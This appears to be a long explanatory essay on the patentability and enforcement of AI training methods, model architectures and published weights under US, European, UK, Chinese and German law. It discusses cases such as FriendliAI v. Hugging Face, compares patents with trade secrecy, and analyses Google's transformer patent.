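A company accused of infringing a patent can ask the court to declare the patent invalid. Eligibility is a question of law, so the Federal Circuit reviews it without deference, although some cases depend on disputed facts about what was conventional. In *In re Rudy* (2020), a case about choosing fishing hooks, the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Office's eligibility guidance is not law and does not bind the court.

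The appeals process also delays an answer, because an applicant can appeal if the Patent Office refuses a claim, but nobody appeals when it accepts one. The Federal Circuit will probably not review a training patent that relied on *Desjardins* until its owner sues someone or a challenger brings the question to court another way. A developer could hold such a patent for years without knowing whether it is valid.

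The Supreme Court shows little sign of intervening. On 16 November 2026, it declined two more requests to review the Federal Circuit's approach to patent eligibility (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

### Technical effect at the European Patent Office

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs from patenting, but only when an application claims them "as such". The European Patent Office interprets this exclusion narrowly, so a claim that involves any hardware, even an ordinary computer, avoids it.

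Inventive step, the European term for non-obviousness, is a harder test to pass. Under an approach named after the *Comvik* decision (2002), only features that help to solve a technical problem can support an inventive step, so mathematics with no technical effect does not count, however ingenious it is.

Mathematics can contribute a technical effect in two main ways. First, it can serve a specific technical purpose, such as detecting irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor. The steps of training a network for that purpose may then also contribute to the technical effect. The office's guidelines do not regard sorting documents by their text alone as a technical purpose. Second, designers can adapt the mathematics to the internal workings of a computer, for example to make better use of its processors.

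This is a problem for developers of general-purpose language models. DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing, the technique for preventing sudden jumps in the loss, makes training more stable whether the finished model is used to write poems or control a factory, so it would be hard to name one technical purpose for it. It also isn't obviously an adaptation to hardware, since it slows training down. A method of training weights to work in four bits, designed around the processors that will run them, would have a better chance of qualifying for a patent.

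Saving storage may not be enough either. In decision T 702/20 (2022), a board of appeal considered a Mitsubishi neural network that had fewer connections than a fully connected one and so needed less storage. The board did not accept the saving as a technical effect in itself, because the network was a different one and would not learn in the same way. Squires counted a saving of storage in DeepMind's favour, but that saving came from using one model in place of several that did comparable work.

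DeepMind nevertheless obtained a European patent on the invention in May 2023 and a second in April 2024. The European Patent Office's record for the first, *Training Machine Learning Models on Multiple Machine Learning Tasks* (2023), also lists patents in Japan and South Korea. Each office examines its own version of the claims, and applicants often narrow them during examination, so a European grant does not show that the broad American claim would have succeeded in Europe. Crowell & Moring advise that an improvement to a model as such is unlikely to be patentable in Europe without a recognised technical effect.

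### The United Kingdom after *Emotional Perception*

British courts used to apply a stricter test. Under *Aerotel v. Telco* (2006), they identified what an invention had contributed and asked whether that contribution was only a computer program or other excluded matter. The Court of Appeal used this approach in 2024 to refuse a patent to Emotional Perception AI.

In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal on 11 February. Its system recommends media files such as music. The system trains a neural network to match measurable properties of a file, such as tempo and tone, with the emotions people report. JUVE Patent reports that the judges still classed a neural network as a computer program, but held that ordinary hardware is enough to avoid the exclusion of computer programs from patent protection. They also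 dropped the *Aerotel* test because it improperly mixed the question of what an invention is with novelty and inventive step.

The ruling does not make every training method patentable. British examiners now have to add what the court called an intermediate step. According to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026), they filter out features that neither contribute to nor interact with the technical character of the invention as a whole. Only the remaining features can support an inventive step. Developers will usually get past the exclusion more easily than before, but may face the same objection to their mathematics when examiners assess inventive step.

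### China's examination rules

Chinese law requires an invention to be a technical solution and excludes rules for mental activities, which include pure mathematics. The China National Intellectual Property Administration considers a claim's mathematical and technical features together, and its examination guidelines include several examples that resemble AI training.

In one example from the guidelines, a method of building a more accurate classification model by increasing the number of training samples is ineligible because it is not tied to any technical field. In another, a method of training a convolutional network to recognise images of any size is eligible because it solves a technical problem in processing image data.

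Since January 2024, the guidelines have also accepted algorithm improvements that have a specific technical connection with a computer's internal structure, such as reducing storage or speeding up processing. Their example is a training method that uses one processor or several depending on the amount of training data. Much work on frontier models aims to use processors efficiently, so this route could suit a company like DeepSeek better than naming a field of application. A method that only improves the model's answers would be harder to patent this way.

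### Publishing before filing

Patent offices judge whether an eligible method is new by comparing it with the prior art, which broadly means everything that was public before the filing date. Developers often publish their methods within months of inventing them, so whether they get a patent can depend on whether they file before they publish.

| Earlier event | United States | European Patent Office and United Kingdom | China |
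|---|---|---|---|
| The inventors published the method themselves | No effect if they file within a year | Usually destroys novelty at once | Usually destroys novelty at once |
| Someone else published it independently | Destroys novelty, unless the inventors had published the same thing first and file within a year of doing so | Destroys novelty | Destroys novelty |
| Someone else had filed an application that was still secret | Counts for novelty and obviousness once published | Counts for novelty only, once published | Counts for novelty only, once published |

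Europe, the United Kingdom and China have six-month exceptions, mostly for disclosures at official exhibitions and disclosures that abused the inventor's trust. China also exempts a few other kinds of disclosure, such as those made at certain academic conferences. Posting a technical report online does not qualify for any of these exceptions.

DeepMind avoided the problem by filing first. It first applied for an American patent on 18 July 2016 and posted the paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues that December. It filed an international application on 18 July 2017. By treaty, an applicant who files abroad within a year can keep the first filing date. If DeepMind had posted the paper before filing any application, it could still have applied in the United States until December 2017, but it could not have obtained a patent in Europe.

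The earlier date covers only what the first application disclosed, and a hurried application may leave things out. If the December paper contained a refinement that DeepMind had left out of its July application, the paper would count as prior art against a European claim to that refinement.

Outsiders cannot yet check whether DeepSeek has applied for a patent on Anticipatory Routing. If it first described the technique in its April 2026 report and had filed nothing, it can apply in the United States until April 2027 but has probably lost the chance to patent it in Europe and China. If it filed shortly before the report, the application would normally stay secret until about October 2027. The lack of a published application in late 2026 therefore doesn't mean the technique is free to use.

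### How publication blocks other people's patents

A publication also counts against rivals who later file for a patent at any patent office, and the publisher doesn't have to apply or pay a fee for this. For example, an American examiner can cite a Chinese technical report against a French applicant.

A publication blocks later patents only as far as its disclosure goes. To destroy a claim's novelty, a single document has to disclose every element of the claim in a way that a skilled engineer could carry out. DeepSeek's report should defeat a later claim to using slightly older weights to assign tokens to experts, but it might not defeat a claim to a rule for deciding how old those weights should be. If that rule is not obvious from the report, a rival could patent it, and DeepSeek would need permission to use it.

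Publishing a method also does not affect a patent application that someone else has already filed. In the United States, a published application counts as prior art from its filing date, or sometimes from the date of an earlier provisional application, rather than from its publication date. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Federal Circuit held in August 2026, in a separate dispute between Dental Monitoring and Align, that an application gets the provisional date only if the provisional supports at least one claim of the later document.

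### What published weights disclose

A developer that publishes weights without a technical report creates much less prior art than one that publishes both. An engineer can read the architecture from the files and the inference code, so the release would probably defeat a later patent claim to that architecture. But the weights do not normally show which update rule, training stages or data mixture produced them, because many different procedures could have led to similar models.

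If a laboratory publishes a model's weights but keeps its training method secret, a rival that later invents the same method independently may be able to patent it, because the method was never made public. American courts have long taken this approach to another party's secret process, as in *W. L. Gore v. Garlock* (1983). The first laboratory could then need a defence for prior users to continue using its own method.

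The laboratory itself may not be able to wait so long to apply for a patent. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), a company had sold an artificial sweetener made by a secret process for more than a year before applying to patent the process. The Federal Circuit held that the sales barred the patents. A court might extend this ruling to a developer that sells access to a model while keeping the training method secret, though its customers buy the model's answers rather than the model itself. Giving the weights away is less like a sale than charging for access.

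### Claims to the weights themselves

A developer might want to patent the weights file instead of the method. The simplest claim would list the numbers in the file. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 500 numbers to a page, the list would take 3.2 billion pages. The claim would also be easy to avoid, since fine-tuning changes the numbers, although American courts sometimes extend a claim to cover insubstantial changes.

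Even a short list of weights would face an eligibility problem. In *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that data in non-physical form does not fall into any of the four categories the Patent Act covers. The original *Desjardins* panel cited this decision. A developer could instead claim a storage device containing the weights, which is a physical object, but courts generally do not treat an old device as new just because it holds new information, unless that information changes how the device works.

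Weights change what a computer does, and developers could cite *Enfish*, where the eligible invention was a data structure. Kim's memorandum describes DeepMind's claims as including "data structure elements". However, the *Enfish* patent covered a way of organising any data in a table, not the entries in a particular table. A set of weights is more like the entries, and the court's remark in *Rensselaer* about adding new content to a database weighs against patenting them.

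Patent law also requires a human inventor who conceived the invention. No engineer had the values of a model's weights in mind before training produced them, and developers face much the same difficulty with copyright. The problem may be less serious in patent law, because in unpredictable fields such as chemistry an inventor can complete the conception by making a substance and recognising what it is. It is unclear whether a court would treat a training run the same way.

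Developers could try to claim any weights that achieve a certain result, such as a benchmark score, instead of listing the weights' numerical values. Such a claim would cover models the developer never built. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a class of antibodies defined by what they do, because the patents did not enable scientists to make the full range. A claim to every model above a given score would be at least as vulnerable to the same challenge.

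Developers can also claim "a model trained by" a new method. American and European examiners assess such a claim by the product, not the process, so a new training method does not make a model patentable if the model is no different from one that engineers could already make. In Europe and the United Kingdom, any distinctive property of the weights would also have to contribute to a technical effect. Developers are therefore more likely to succeed by claiming the training method, or a computer or storage medium programmed to carry it out. DeepMind's application includes all three.

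## What a patent reaches once the weights are public

Once a developer has published its weights, a patent on a training method and a patent on an architecture affect different people. In the United States, a training-method patent stops rivals from using the method there, but it probably doesn't stop anyone from running weights trained abroad. An architecture patent covers everyone who runs the model in the country, even if they don't know about the patent. Germany may be stricter about weights trained abroad, because its courts treat some kinds of data as the product of a patented process.

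### One model and five users

Suppose a laboratory in California holds two valid United States patents. One claims a training method that assigns tokens to experts using weights from an earlier training step, as DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing does. The other claims a computer that runs a model with a particular arrangement of experts.

Two rivals use both inventions without permission. One trains its model in Texas. The other trains in Singapore and publishes the weights, which an American website hosts. A company in Ohio runs the Singapore model for its customers, and a hobbyist in Oregon fine-tunes it at home. The likely results under American law are:

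| User | Training-method patent | Architecture patent |
|---|---|---|
| Texas rival | Infringes | Infringes, because training runs the model |
| Singapore rival | Does not infringe | Liable if it knowingly encourages Americans to run the model |
| Hosting site | Does not infringe | Probably not liable for storing the file |
| Ohio company | Probably does not infringe | Infringes |
| Oregon hobbyist | Infringes only by using the method | Infringes, though a lawsuit is unlikely |

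### Carrying out a method and running a computer

Section 271 of the Patent Act (United States Code, *Infringement of Patents*, 2018) forbids making, using, selling or offering to sell a patented invention in the United States, or importing one into the country, without permission. Anyone who does one of these things themselves is a direct infringer.

The Texas rival uses the patented method when it trains, but copying or running the finished weights does not carry out that method. The hobbyist's fine-tuning would infringe only if it also used older weights to assign tokens. If the software did this only after a jump in the loss, as DeepSeek's does, a run without jumps might not infringe.

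A claim to a computer works differently. AT&T had a patent on a computer that compressed recorded speech, and Microsoft's Windows contained code that could do this. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), neither Windows nor the computer infringed the patent until Windows was installed on the computer. By the same reasoning, a weights file on a disk does not infringe the architecture patent, but a computer that has loaded the weights and the inference code does. The Ohio company therefore infringes, and so does the hobbyist, because fine-tuning involves running the model.

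Whether the hosting site infringes depends on the wording of the claim. If the laboratory had claimed a storage medium containing instructions for running the architecture, the site might infringe just by putting a copy on its server. Such a claim fits inference code better than weights, which are numbers and not obviously instructions. But many releases, including DeepSeek's, include both in the same repository.

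### Encouraging other people to infringe

Someone who doesn't infringe a patent directly can still be liable for inducing others to infringe it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hikma Pharmaceuticals v. Amarin Pharma* lists three requirements. Somebody must infringe directly, the defendant must actively encourage the infringing acts, and it must know that those acts infringe a patent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can satisfy the knowledge requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that it is encouraging infringement and deliberately avoids finding out.

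The Supreme Court clarified the third requirement in June 2026. Hikma sold a generic drug whose label left out the patented use of reducing the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Amarin, the patent owner, argued that Hikma's label, website and press releases would still lead doctors to prescribe the drug for that use. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the Court unanimously held that Amarin had to show that Hikma actively encouraged the patented use. It was not enough that doctors could read Hikma's statements as instructions, or that a distributor knew some of its customers were infringing.

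The hosting site should therefore be fairly safe if it only stores the weights, even after the laboratory complains. This is not guaranteed, however, because the US notice-and-takedown system for copyright does not cover patents. The site would face a greater risk of liability if it also published a guide to running the model, and it would infringe directly if it ran the model on its own servers.

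The Singapore rival has a weaker defence than Hikma if it knows about the architecture patent and explains how to run its model. Doctors could prescribe Hikma's drug for another use that no valid patent covered, but users cannot run these weights without using the patented architecture. National Law Review's *Hikma v. Amarin and a Clarified Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2026) gives a similar example of inducement, a software company whose documentation explains every step of a patented process to users. Writing the instructions in Singapore would not help the rival, because the Federal Circuit held in *Merial v. Cipla* (2012) that people abroad can induce infringement in the United States. The laboratory might still struggle to collect any damages.

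American law also bars people from selling, offering to sell or importing components that they know are specially made for infringement and have no other substantial use. Weights arguably fit this description, since they work properly only in the architecture they were trained for. But a free download is hard to describe as a sale, and it is unclear whether sending a file over the internet counts as importing it.

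### Training or running the model in another country

The Singapore rival does not infringe the training-method patent because American method claims cover only what people do in the United States. In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that using a method infringes only if every step takes place in the country. A developer that carried out one step on servers abroad could rely on this ruling.

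The same court treated NTP's claims to whole systems differently. It held that customers used the BlackBerry system in the United States because they controlled it and benefited from it there, even though one part was in Canada. The Ohio company might therefore still face a claim if it moved the model to Canadian servers. The laboratory's case would be weaker than NTP's, because BlackBerry customers had part of the patented system with them in the United States, whereas the computer in the laboratory's claim would be entirely in Canada.

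Section 271(f) extends American patents to people who supply components from the United States for others to combine abroad into the patented invention. If the Texas rival published its weights and users in France ran them, the laboratory could argue that the rival had exported a component of the patented computer.

AT&T made a similar argument against Microsoft, which had sent master copies of Windows to computer manufacturers abroad. The manufacturers copied the masters and installed the copies. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied the installed copies from the United States. The Court reasoned that only a physical copy of Windows could be a component, and it compared software in the abstract to a blueprint. It added that AT&T's remedy was to obtain and enforce foreign patents.

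The decision gives the Texas rival a good but imperfect defence. The Court did not decide what would happen if a manufacturer installed Windows directly from Microsoft's own disk, and the laboratory might argue that a direct download is similar. But the French user's computer makes the stored copy, and makes another when it loads the weights into memory. The training-method patent would help the laboratory even less, because the Federal Circuit held in *Cardiac Pacemakers v. St. Jude Medical* (2009) that section 271(f) does not apply to method claims. *Microsoft* remains good law. The Court left it to Congress to close the "loophole" for software, and Congress does not appear to have done so.

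### Weights as a product under American law

The laboratory's best chance of enforcing its training-method patent against the Ohio company is section 271(g), which forbids importing, selling or using in the United States "a product which is made by" a process patented there. It applies even when the manufacturer carried out the process abroad. If weights count as a product of training, the Ohio company infringes the patent by running them.

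The main obstacle is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals* (2003). Housey had patented a method of screening substances for their effect on a protein. It argued that Bayer infringed by importing the screening data and selling drugs identified by the screening. The court held that "made" in section 271(g) means manufactured, so the section covers physical goods but not information. The drugs were physical goods, but the section didn't cover them either because the screening had only identified them.

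The laboratory could try to distinguish weights from Housey's data. Screening results describe a substance that already exists, whereas training creates something a computer uses to do its work. In *CNET v. Etilize* (2007), a federal trial court in California accepted that an electronic catalogue could be a product under section 271(g). The laboratory could also point out that the Supreme Court treated a physical copy of Windows as a component of a computer.

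But the comparison with Windows also helps the Ohio company. If every stored copy of the weights is a separate physical thing, the company's copy came from a download in Ohio, not from training in Singapore, so the laboratory would probably lose on appeal.

*Bayer* still appears to be good law. The Federal Circuit cited it as support in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), when it held that the commission's power to block imported "articles" covers only material things. That case concerned digital models of teeth sent to the United States over the internet.

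Even if a court accepted that weights are a product, section 271(g) would stop applying once later processes had materially changed them. Fine-tuning changes the numbers but usually leaves most of the model's abilities intact, so it is unclear whether the section would still cover a fine-tuned model. The section also gives patent owners no remedy for noncommercial use if they have an adequate remedy against someone else, such as the importer. This would usually protect the hobbyist from a claim based on the training-method patent.

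### Data as a product in Germany

Article 64(2) of the European Patent Convention has a similar rule, which extends a patent on a process to the products directly obtained by that process. Germany's patent statute has the same rule, and German courts have applied it to data. To use it, the California laboratory would need a patent with effect in Germany.

The leading case is *MPEG-2-Videosignalcodierung* (2012), about a patented method of encoding video for DVDs. Wolters Kluwer's *Data as a product directly obtained by a process* explains that a test buyer for the patent owner gave the defendant a master tape of encoded video and ordered DVDs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that encoded video can be the direct product of an encoding method. The law firm Grünecker writes in *Der Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über Schutz des unmittelbaren Verfahrenserzeugnisses* that the protection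 extends to the discs that store the data.

The Bundesgerichtshof limited this rule in *Rezeptortyrosinkinase II* (2016), a case about a patented genetic test. A sequence of data counts as a product only if the process has given it technical properties and the data could itself be the subject of a product patent. The test results did not qualify because they only conveyed information. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), the two decisions differ because the earlier one protected the technical format of the video data, not its content.

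Weights do not fit neatly with either test results or encoded video. A person can learn almost nothing by reading them, unlike test results, but most training methods do not give them a distinctive format, as video encoding does. A method that trains weights to work in four bits would produce a file with a recognisable technical property, so the laboratory could reasonably compare that file to encoded video. Anticipatory Routing leaves the finished weights in the same format as any others, so a claim based on it would be much harder to win.

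If a German court accepted that the weights were a direct product, the laboratory could use its training-method patent far more widely than in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's *Monopoly on test results* notes that the rule applies even if someone carried out the method abroad and imported the product. LG München I's *Erfolgloser Zwangslizenzeinwand bei fehlender marktbeherrschender Stellung* (2023) followed the 2012 case and held that data sent over the internet can qualify as a direct product without a physical carrier. The Singapore rival could then infringe by offering the weights to people in Germany, and a German company could infringe by running them.

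The claim could still fail on the word "directly", since developers often train a model through several more stages after the patented one. In *Pioneer v. Warner* (1997), the English Court of Appeal held that finished compact discs were not a direct product of the process for making the master disc, because they came from further important steps. Downloading weights makes an exact copy, so it should not matter much, but later fine-tuning might, particularly if it removed the property that the patented method had given the weights.

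### Research and private use

American patent law has only a very narrow exception for experiments. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a physicist sued his former university for continuing to use equipment covered by his patents. The Federal Circuit held that the exception covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry. University research does not qualify, even if it makes no money, because it furthers the university's business of teaching and research. Section 271(e) has a broader exception, but it is for developing information that drug regulators require.

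European countries allow more research use of patented inventions than the United States does. Vesala and Ballardini explain in *AI and IPR Infringement* that their research exception covers research on a patented invention, but not research that uses the invention as a tool to study something else. A university in Munich could train models with and without Anticipatory Routing to find out why the technique works, but it would need permission to use the technique to train a model for finding tumours. An American university would risk infringing in either case.

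The hobbyist would also be safer in Europe, because Germany and the United Kingdom exempt private, noncommercial acts from patent infringement. Chinese law forbids the unauthorised use of a patented invention only for production or business purposes, and has an exception for scientific research. In the United States, the hobbyist would have to argue that they fine-tuned the model at home only for amusement or out of curiosity. The argument might succeed, but the hobbyist's main protection is that the damages would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

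### *FriendliAI v. Hugging Face*

FriendliAI, a South Korean company, sued Hugging Face for patent infringement in Delaware on 28 July 2023, according to Akin's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023). The suit was over openly published AI software and concerned a way of running models. Hugging Face hosts models and also publishes software that others can use to run them.

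The patent, number 11,442,775, covers a way of handling several users' requests at once. A language model has to run once for every token it produces. In older systems, the server groups requests into a batch and can't start a new one until the longest has finished. If a batch contains $n$ requests and request $i$ needs $\ell_i$ tokens, the fraction of the batch's capacity that does useful work is

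$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n \times \max(\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n)}$$

If a server batches four requests of 20, 50, 80 and 200 tokens until the longest finishes, they use 350 of the 800 available places, or about 44 per cent. In *ORCA*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that avoids this waste by reconsidering the batch after every token, so that the server can replace a finished request immediately. This technique is now called continuous batching. The patent's inventors, who also wrote the paper, applied for the patent before publishing the paper.

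Hugging Face released its program, Text Generation Inference, in February 2023. ExParte's *Friendliai Inc v. Hugging Face Inc* summarises the complaint, which focused on claim 10. That claim covers a storage medium containing instructions to add a new request to a batch after determining that the hardware has enough free memory. FriendliAI complained about Hugging Face's use of the program in its own services and about the copies it offered for download. It also alleged that Hugging Face encouraged customers to infringe through its documentation.

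The inducement allegation might have survived the stricter test in *Hikma*, because Hugging Face advertised continuous batching as a feature of the program. FriendliAI would also have had to show that Hugging Face knew about the patent, and FriendliAI's lawyers had sent a letter only a week before the lawsuit. FriendliAI also alleged that Hugging Face had copied the technique from the ORCA paper, but reading a paper does not prove knowledge of a patent. FriendliAI might also have struggled to show that the program checked available memory as the claim required.

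FriendliAI's lawsuit against Hugging Face ended before a court decided any of these issues. Hugging Face challenged the patent at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board exactly one year after FriendliAI sued. The companies reached a confidential settlement on 8 January 2025 and ended the lawsuit permanently, with neither side recovering its costs, according to PatSnap's *FriendliAI v. Hugging Face*. Docket Alarm's *Hugging Face, Inc. v. FriendliAI Inc* shows that the Board closed its case on 23 January, before deciding whether to review the patent.

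Because the settlement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it protects people who downloaded the program. A licence from Hugging Face alone could not give them rights under FriendliAI's patent. Open software still includes continuous batching despite the lawsuit. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the technique in another of the company's widely used open libraries.

### Proving how someone trained a model

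FriendliAI could study software that Hugging Face had published. The California laboratory could likewise download the Singapore rival's weights and inference code and compare them with its architecture patent. It would still need evidence that the Ohio company was running the model, but companies often tell customers which model they use.

It is much harder to find out whether someone used a patented training method, because the finished weights rarely show how a developer produced them. The best evidence is in the training code and logs, which developers normally keep secret, so a patent owner may have to rely on what developers publish about their training.

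The American patent owner AIIA sued the Finnish company MVision AI in Texas on 24 October 2025 over patent 11,257,272, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Imaging Company Accused of Infringing Synthetic-Data Patent* (2025). MVision makes software that helps doctors plan radiotherapy. The patent covers ways of generating artificial images to train machine learning models. The method is to build a virtual scene, place three-dimensional objects in it, add textures, simulate a camera and put the resulting images in a training dataset.

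Reed Smith explains that AIIA compared these steps with MVision's publications, including a January 2023 blog post about using neural networks to produce artificial CT scans from MRI scans. Reed Smith advises companies to describe what their products achieve and, where possible, to avoid explaining their training methods step by step.

The blog post helps AIIA but doesn't look conclusive, because converting an MRI scan into a CT scan is not obviously the same as placing objects in a virtual scene and photographing them with a simulated camera. AIIA has to prove every element of its claim, so a detailed publication can also help a defendant show that it did something else. If MVision generated its images and trained its models in Finland, a claim to the method would not cover that work, and AIIA would face the same difficulty with section 271(g) as the California laboratory.

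AIIA's case against MVision was part of a larger campaign. RPX's *New Synthetic Image Training Litigation Filed Against Backdrop of Complicated Ties* (2025) counted seven lawsuits AIIA had filed within a couple of weeks, including an earlier one against MVision in Florida. AIIA dropped the Florida case after 43 days, according to PatSnap, without giving up the right to sue again. A patent owner that wants to sue many companies at once can save a lot of work if those companies have all described their training methods online.

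A patent owner has few options against a developer that publishes nothing. An American court can order the developer to hand over training code and logs, but only after the patent owner files a complaint with enough facts to make infringement plausible. A former employee might supply those facts, but doing so could breach a duty of confidence.

The law sometimes makes the defendant prove that it used a different process. In the United States, the patent owner must first show that the defendant's product was probably made by the patented process and that it made reasonable efforts to find out which process the defendant used, but failed. Housey tried to rely on this rule against Bayer. The rule applies only to products, so it would not help the California laboratory if weights are merely information.

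The TRIPS Agreement requires World Trade Organization members to have a similar rule for identical products, but two models trained by the same method are rarely identical. Vesala and Ballardini suggest a related approach for a neural network that imitates a patented process, such as a method of sharpening images. If the network consistently gives the same results as the process, a court could require the developer to show that the network works differently. They found no court that had considered this approach. It would be hard to extend to training methods because different methods can produce models with similar abilities.

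If the California laboratory's patent existed and DeepSeek had trained in the United States, DeepSeek's own technical report would provide much of the evidence of infringement. But if a competitor used the same technique in secret, even after learning it from the report, the laboratory might never have enough evidence to sue.

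## Patents or secrecy: what developers choose for their methods

A developer with a new training method can patent it, keep it secret or publish it for anyone to use. Secrecy usually suits a method that leaves no trace in the finished model, because a patent would disclose the method to rivals and the developer could rarely catch them using it. Patents suit architectures better, since anyone can inspect the architecture of a published model. Large technology companies have patented both kinds of technique anyway, and some say they did so defensively, to deter lawsuits.

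### What a patent application gives away

The 18-month publication rule applies whether or not the patent office grants the patent, so an applicant refused after publication has disclosed the method without getting a patent. This happened with DeepMind's claims in *Desjardins*, though DeepMind lost little because it had already described the method in a paper.

Applicants can reduce this risk by withdrawing an application before the office publishes it, and an American applicant who doesn't file abroad can ask for secrecy until grant. They also don't have to disclose everything of value. DeepMind had to explain how to calculate each weight's importance, but didn't have to hand over its models or data. American applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 courts have not been able to invalidate a patent for omitting it. In practice, a developer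 can patent the central step of a method and keep much of the surrounding know-how secret.

If open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated, rivals may also find an equivalent technique in the eighteen months before the application is published. Publication would then do the developer little harm, but the patent may arrive too late to give it much of a lead.

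### What a release leaves secret

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and neither is anything engineers can readily work out from the files, including the architecture and sometimes passages of the training data.

The training method is much harder to recover. With the simple update rule, in which each step subtracts the gradient $g_t$ times the learning rate $\eta$, the total change over $T$ steps is

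$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{T-1})$$

DeepSeek published both the base and finished versions of its model, so anyone can subtract one from the other and see which weights the later training changed most. But many different sequences of updates can produce the same difference, so the subtraction doesn't reveal the practice tasks, the scoring rules or the order of the stages.

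A technical report can reveal far more than the weights do. Outsiders could hardly have discovered Anticipatory Routing from the weights alone, but DeepSeek's report described it and so ended any secrecy in the method.

If experts would need months to infer part of a method from the released weights, that part may remain a trade secret. But the first person to work it out can lawfully use or publish it.

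### Proving that a rival used a secret

xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that xAI's former employees had taken. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI alleged that eight engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in 2025, and that two of them took source code and other confidential material. A federal judge in California dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the material. She gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint.

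xAI had earlier obtained a court order that kept one of the engineers from starting at OpenAI, which then withdrew his job offer. This weakened xAI's case, because it was hard to argue that OpenAI had used whatever he took.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that its secrets contributed to OpenAI's models. Ordinary software can contain obvious signs of copying, such as the unusual bugs that the rival program allegedly shared with the original in *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015). A stolen training method seldom leaves such signs, and Beck Reed Riden add that even developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

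A company's code repositories and training logs can show whether its engineers ran stolen code, even if nobody understands the resulting model. But the code's owner normally sees those records only after persuading a judge to let the case proceed.

Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence instead. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company showed that a rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of the company's employees left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof. Speed is weaker evidence against an AI laboratory, because laboratories often release models with new abilities and can learn legally from each other's reports.

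A patent owner needs the same internal records, though it doesn't have to prove copying. A patent is therefore most useful for a technique that rivals are likely to invent independently and cannot easily hide. A developer that only wants to stop others from patenting its method can publish the method.

### Why companies patent what they publish

Many companies have patented AI techniques while giving away research and code. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) found this pattern at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent. Google, Amazon and Facebook had even urged the Supreme Court in 2014 to make abstract software harder to patent.

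Calvin and Leung explain the patents partly as a way to discourage rivals from suing. If Microsoft sued Google over an AI patent, Google could countersue over any of its own patents that Microsoft's products infringe, including patents unrelated to AI. Both companies would face large legal bills and might have to withdraw products. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, compared this in 2013 to "mutually assured destruction". Collecting patents to deter lawsuits is called defensive patenting.

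Google and DeepMind said they held their AI patents defensively. Facebook said only that its filings did not indicate plans to sue, and IBM said its portfolio reflected its commitment to research. These statements do not bind the companies, and a company in financial trouble might sue or sell its patents to someone who will.

Keeping patents is expensive. At the rates Calvin and Leung list, a large company paid $12,600 in renewal fees to keep one American patent in force for its full term. Publishing research has commercial benefits. Apple began sharing machine learning research in 2017 after secrecy made it hard to recruit researchers, and Google hoped free AI software would bring customers to its cloud service.

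### Google's transformer patents

Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers described in June 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Google had filed its first patent application for it 20 days earlier. One of the resulting US patents is number 10,719,764, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020).

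Claim 1 covers computers that run a network for turning one sequence into another. The network must have a decoder, which generates the output step by step, and each of the decoder's subnetworks must use self-attention. This means that the network updates its representation of one position using information from other positions in the same sequence. In Google's paper, the calculation is essentially

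$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents position $i$, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are grids of weights that produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the larger the share $a_{ij}$ of $v_j$ in the updated representation $z_i$. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a model might give "cat" a large share when updating "it".

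The claim requires queries, keys and values but not this exact formula, so changing how the network calculates the shares would not avoid it. Training new weights would not avoid it either, because the claim covers the arrangement of the calculation, whatever values the weights have. The patent's other independent claims cover a storage medium and a method with much the same features.

Google's original design also had an encoder, a separate component that reads the input. Most current language models have only a decoder, but claim 1 doesn't mention an encoder. Google could argue that a user's prompt is the input sequence and the model's answer is the output sequence. A defendant might reply that its software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and calculates attention only for the newest one. The claim arguably requires a fresh calculation for each earlier position at every step.

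Google does not appear to have sued anyone for infringing this patent as of late 2026, but it still could. The patent should last until May 2038 if Google pays the renewal fees, and American courts can award damages for infringement that occurred up to six years before a lawsuit. In *SCA Hygiene v. First Quality* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an owner's delay in suing does not bar damages for that period. A defendant would have to show something more, such as that Google had misled it into believing it would not be sued.

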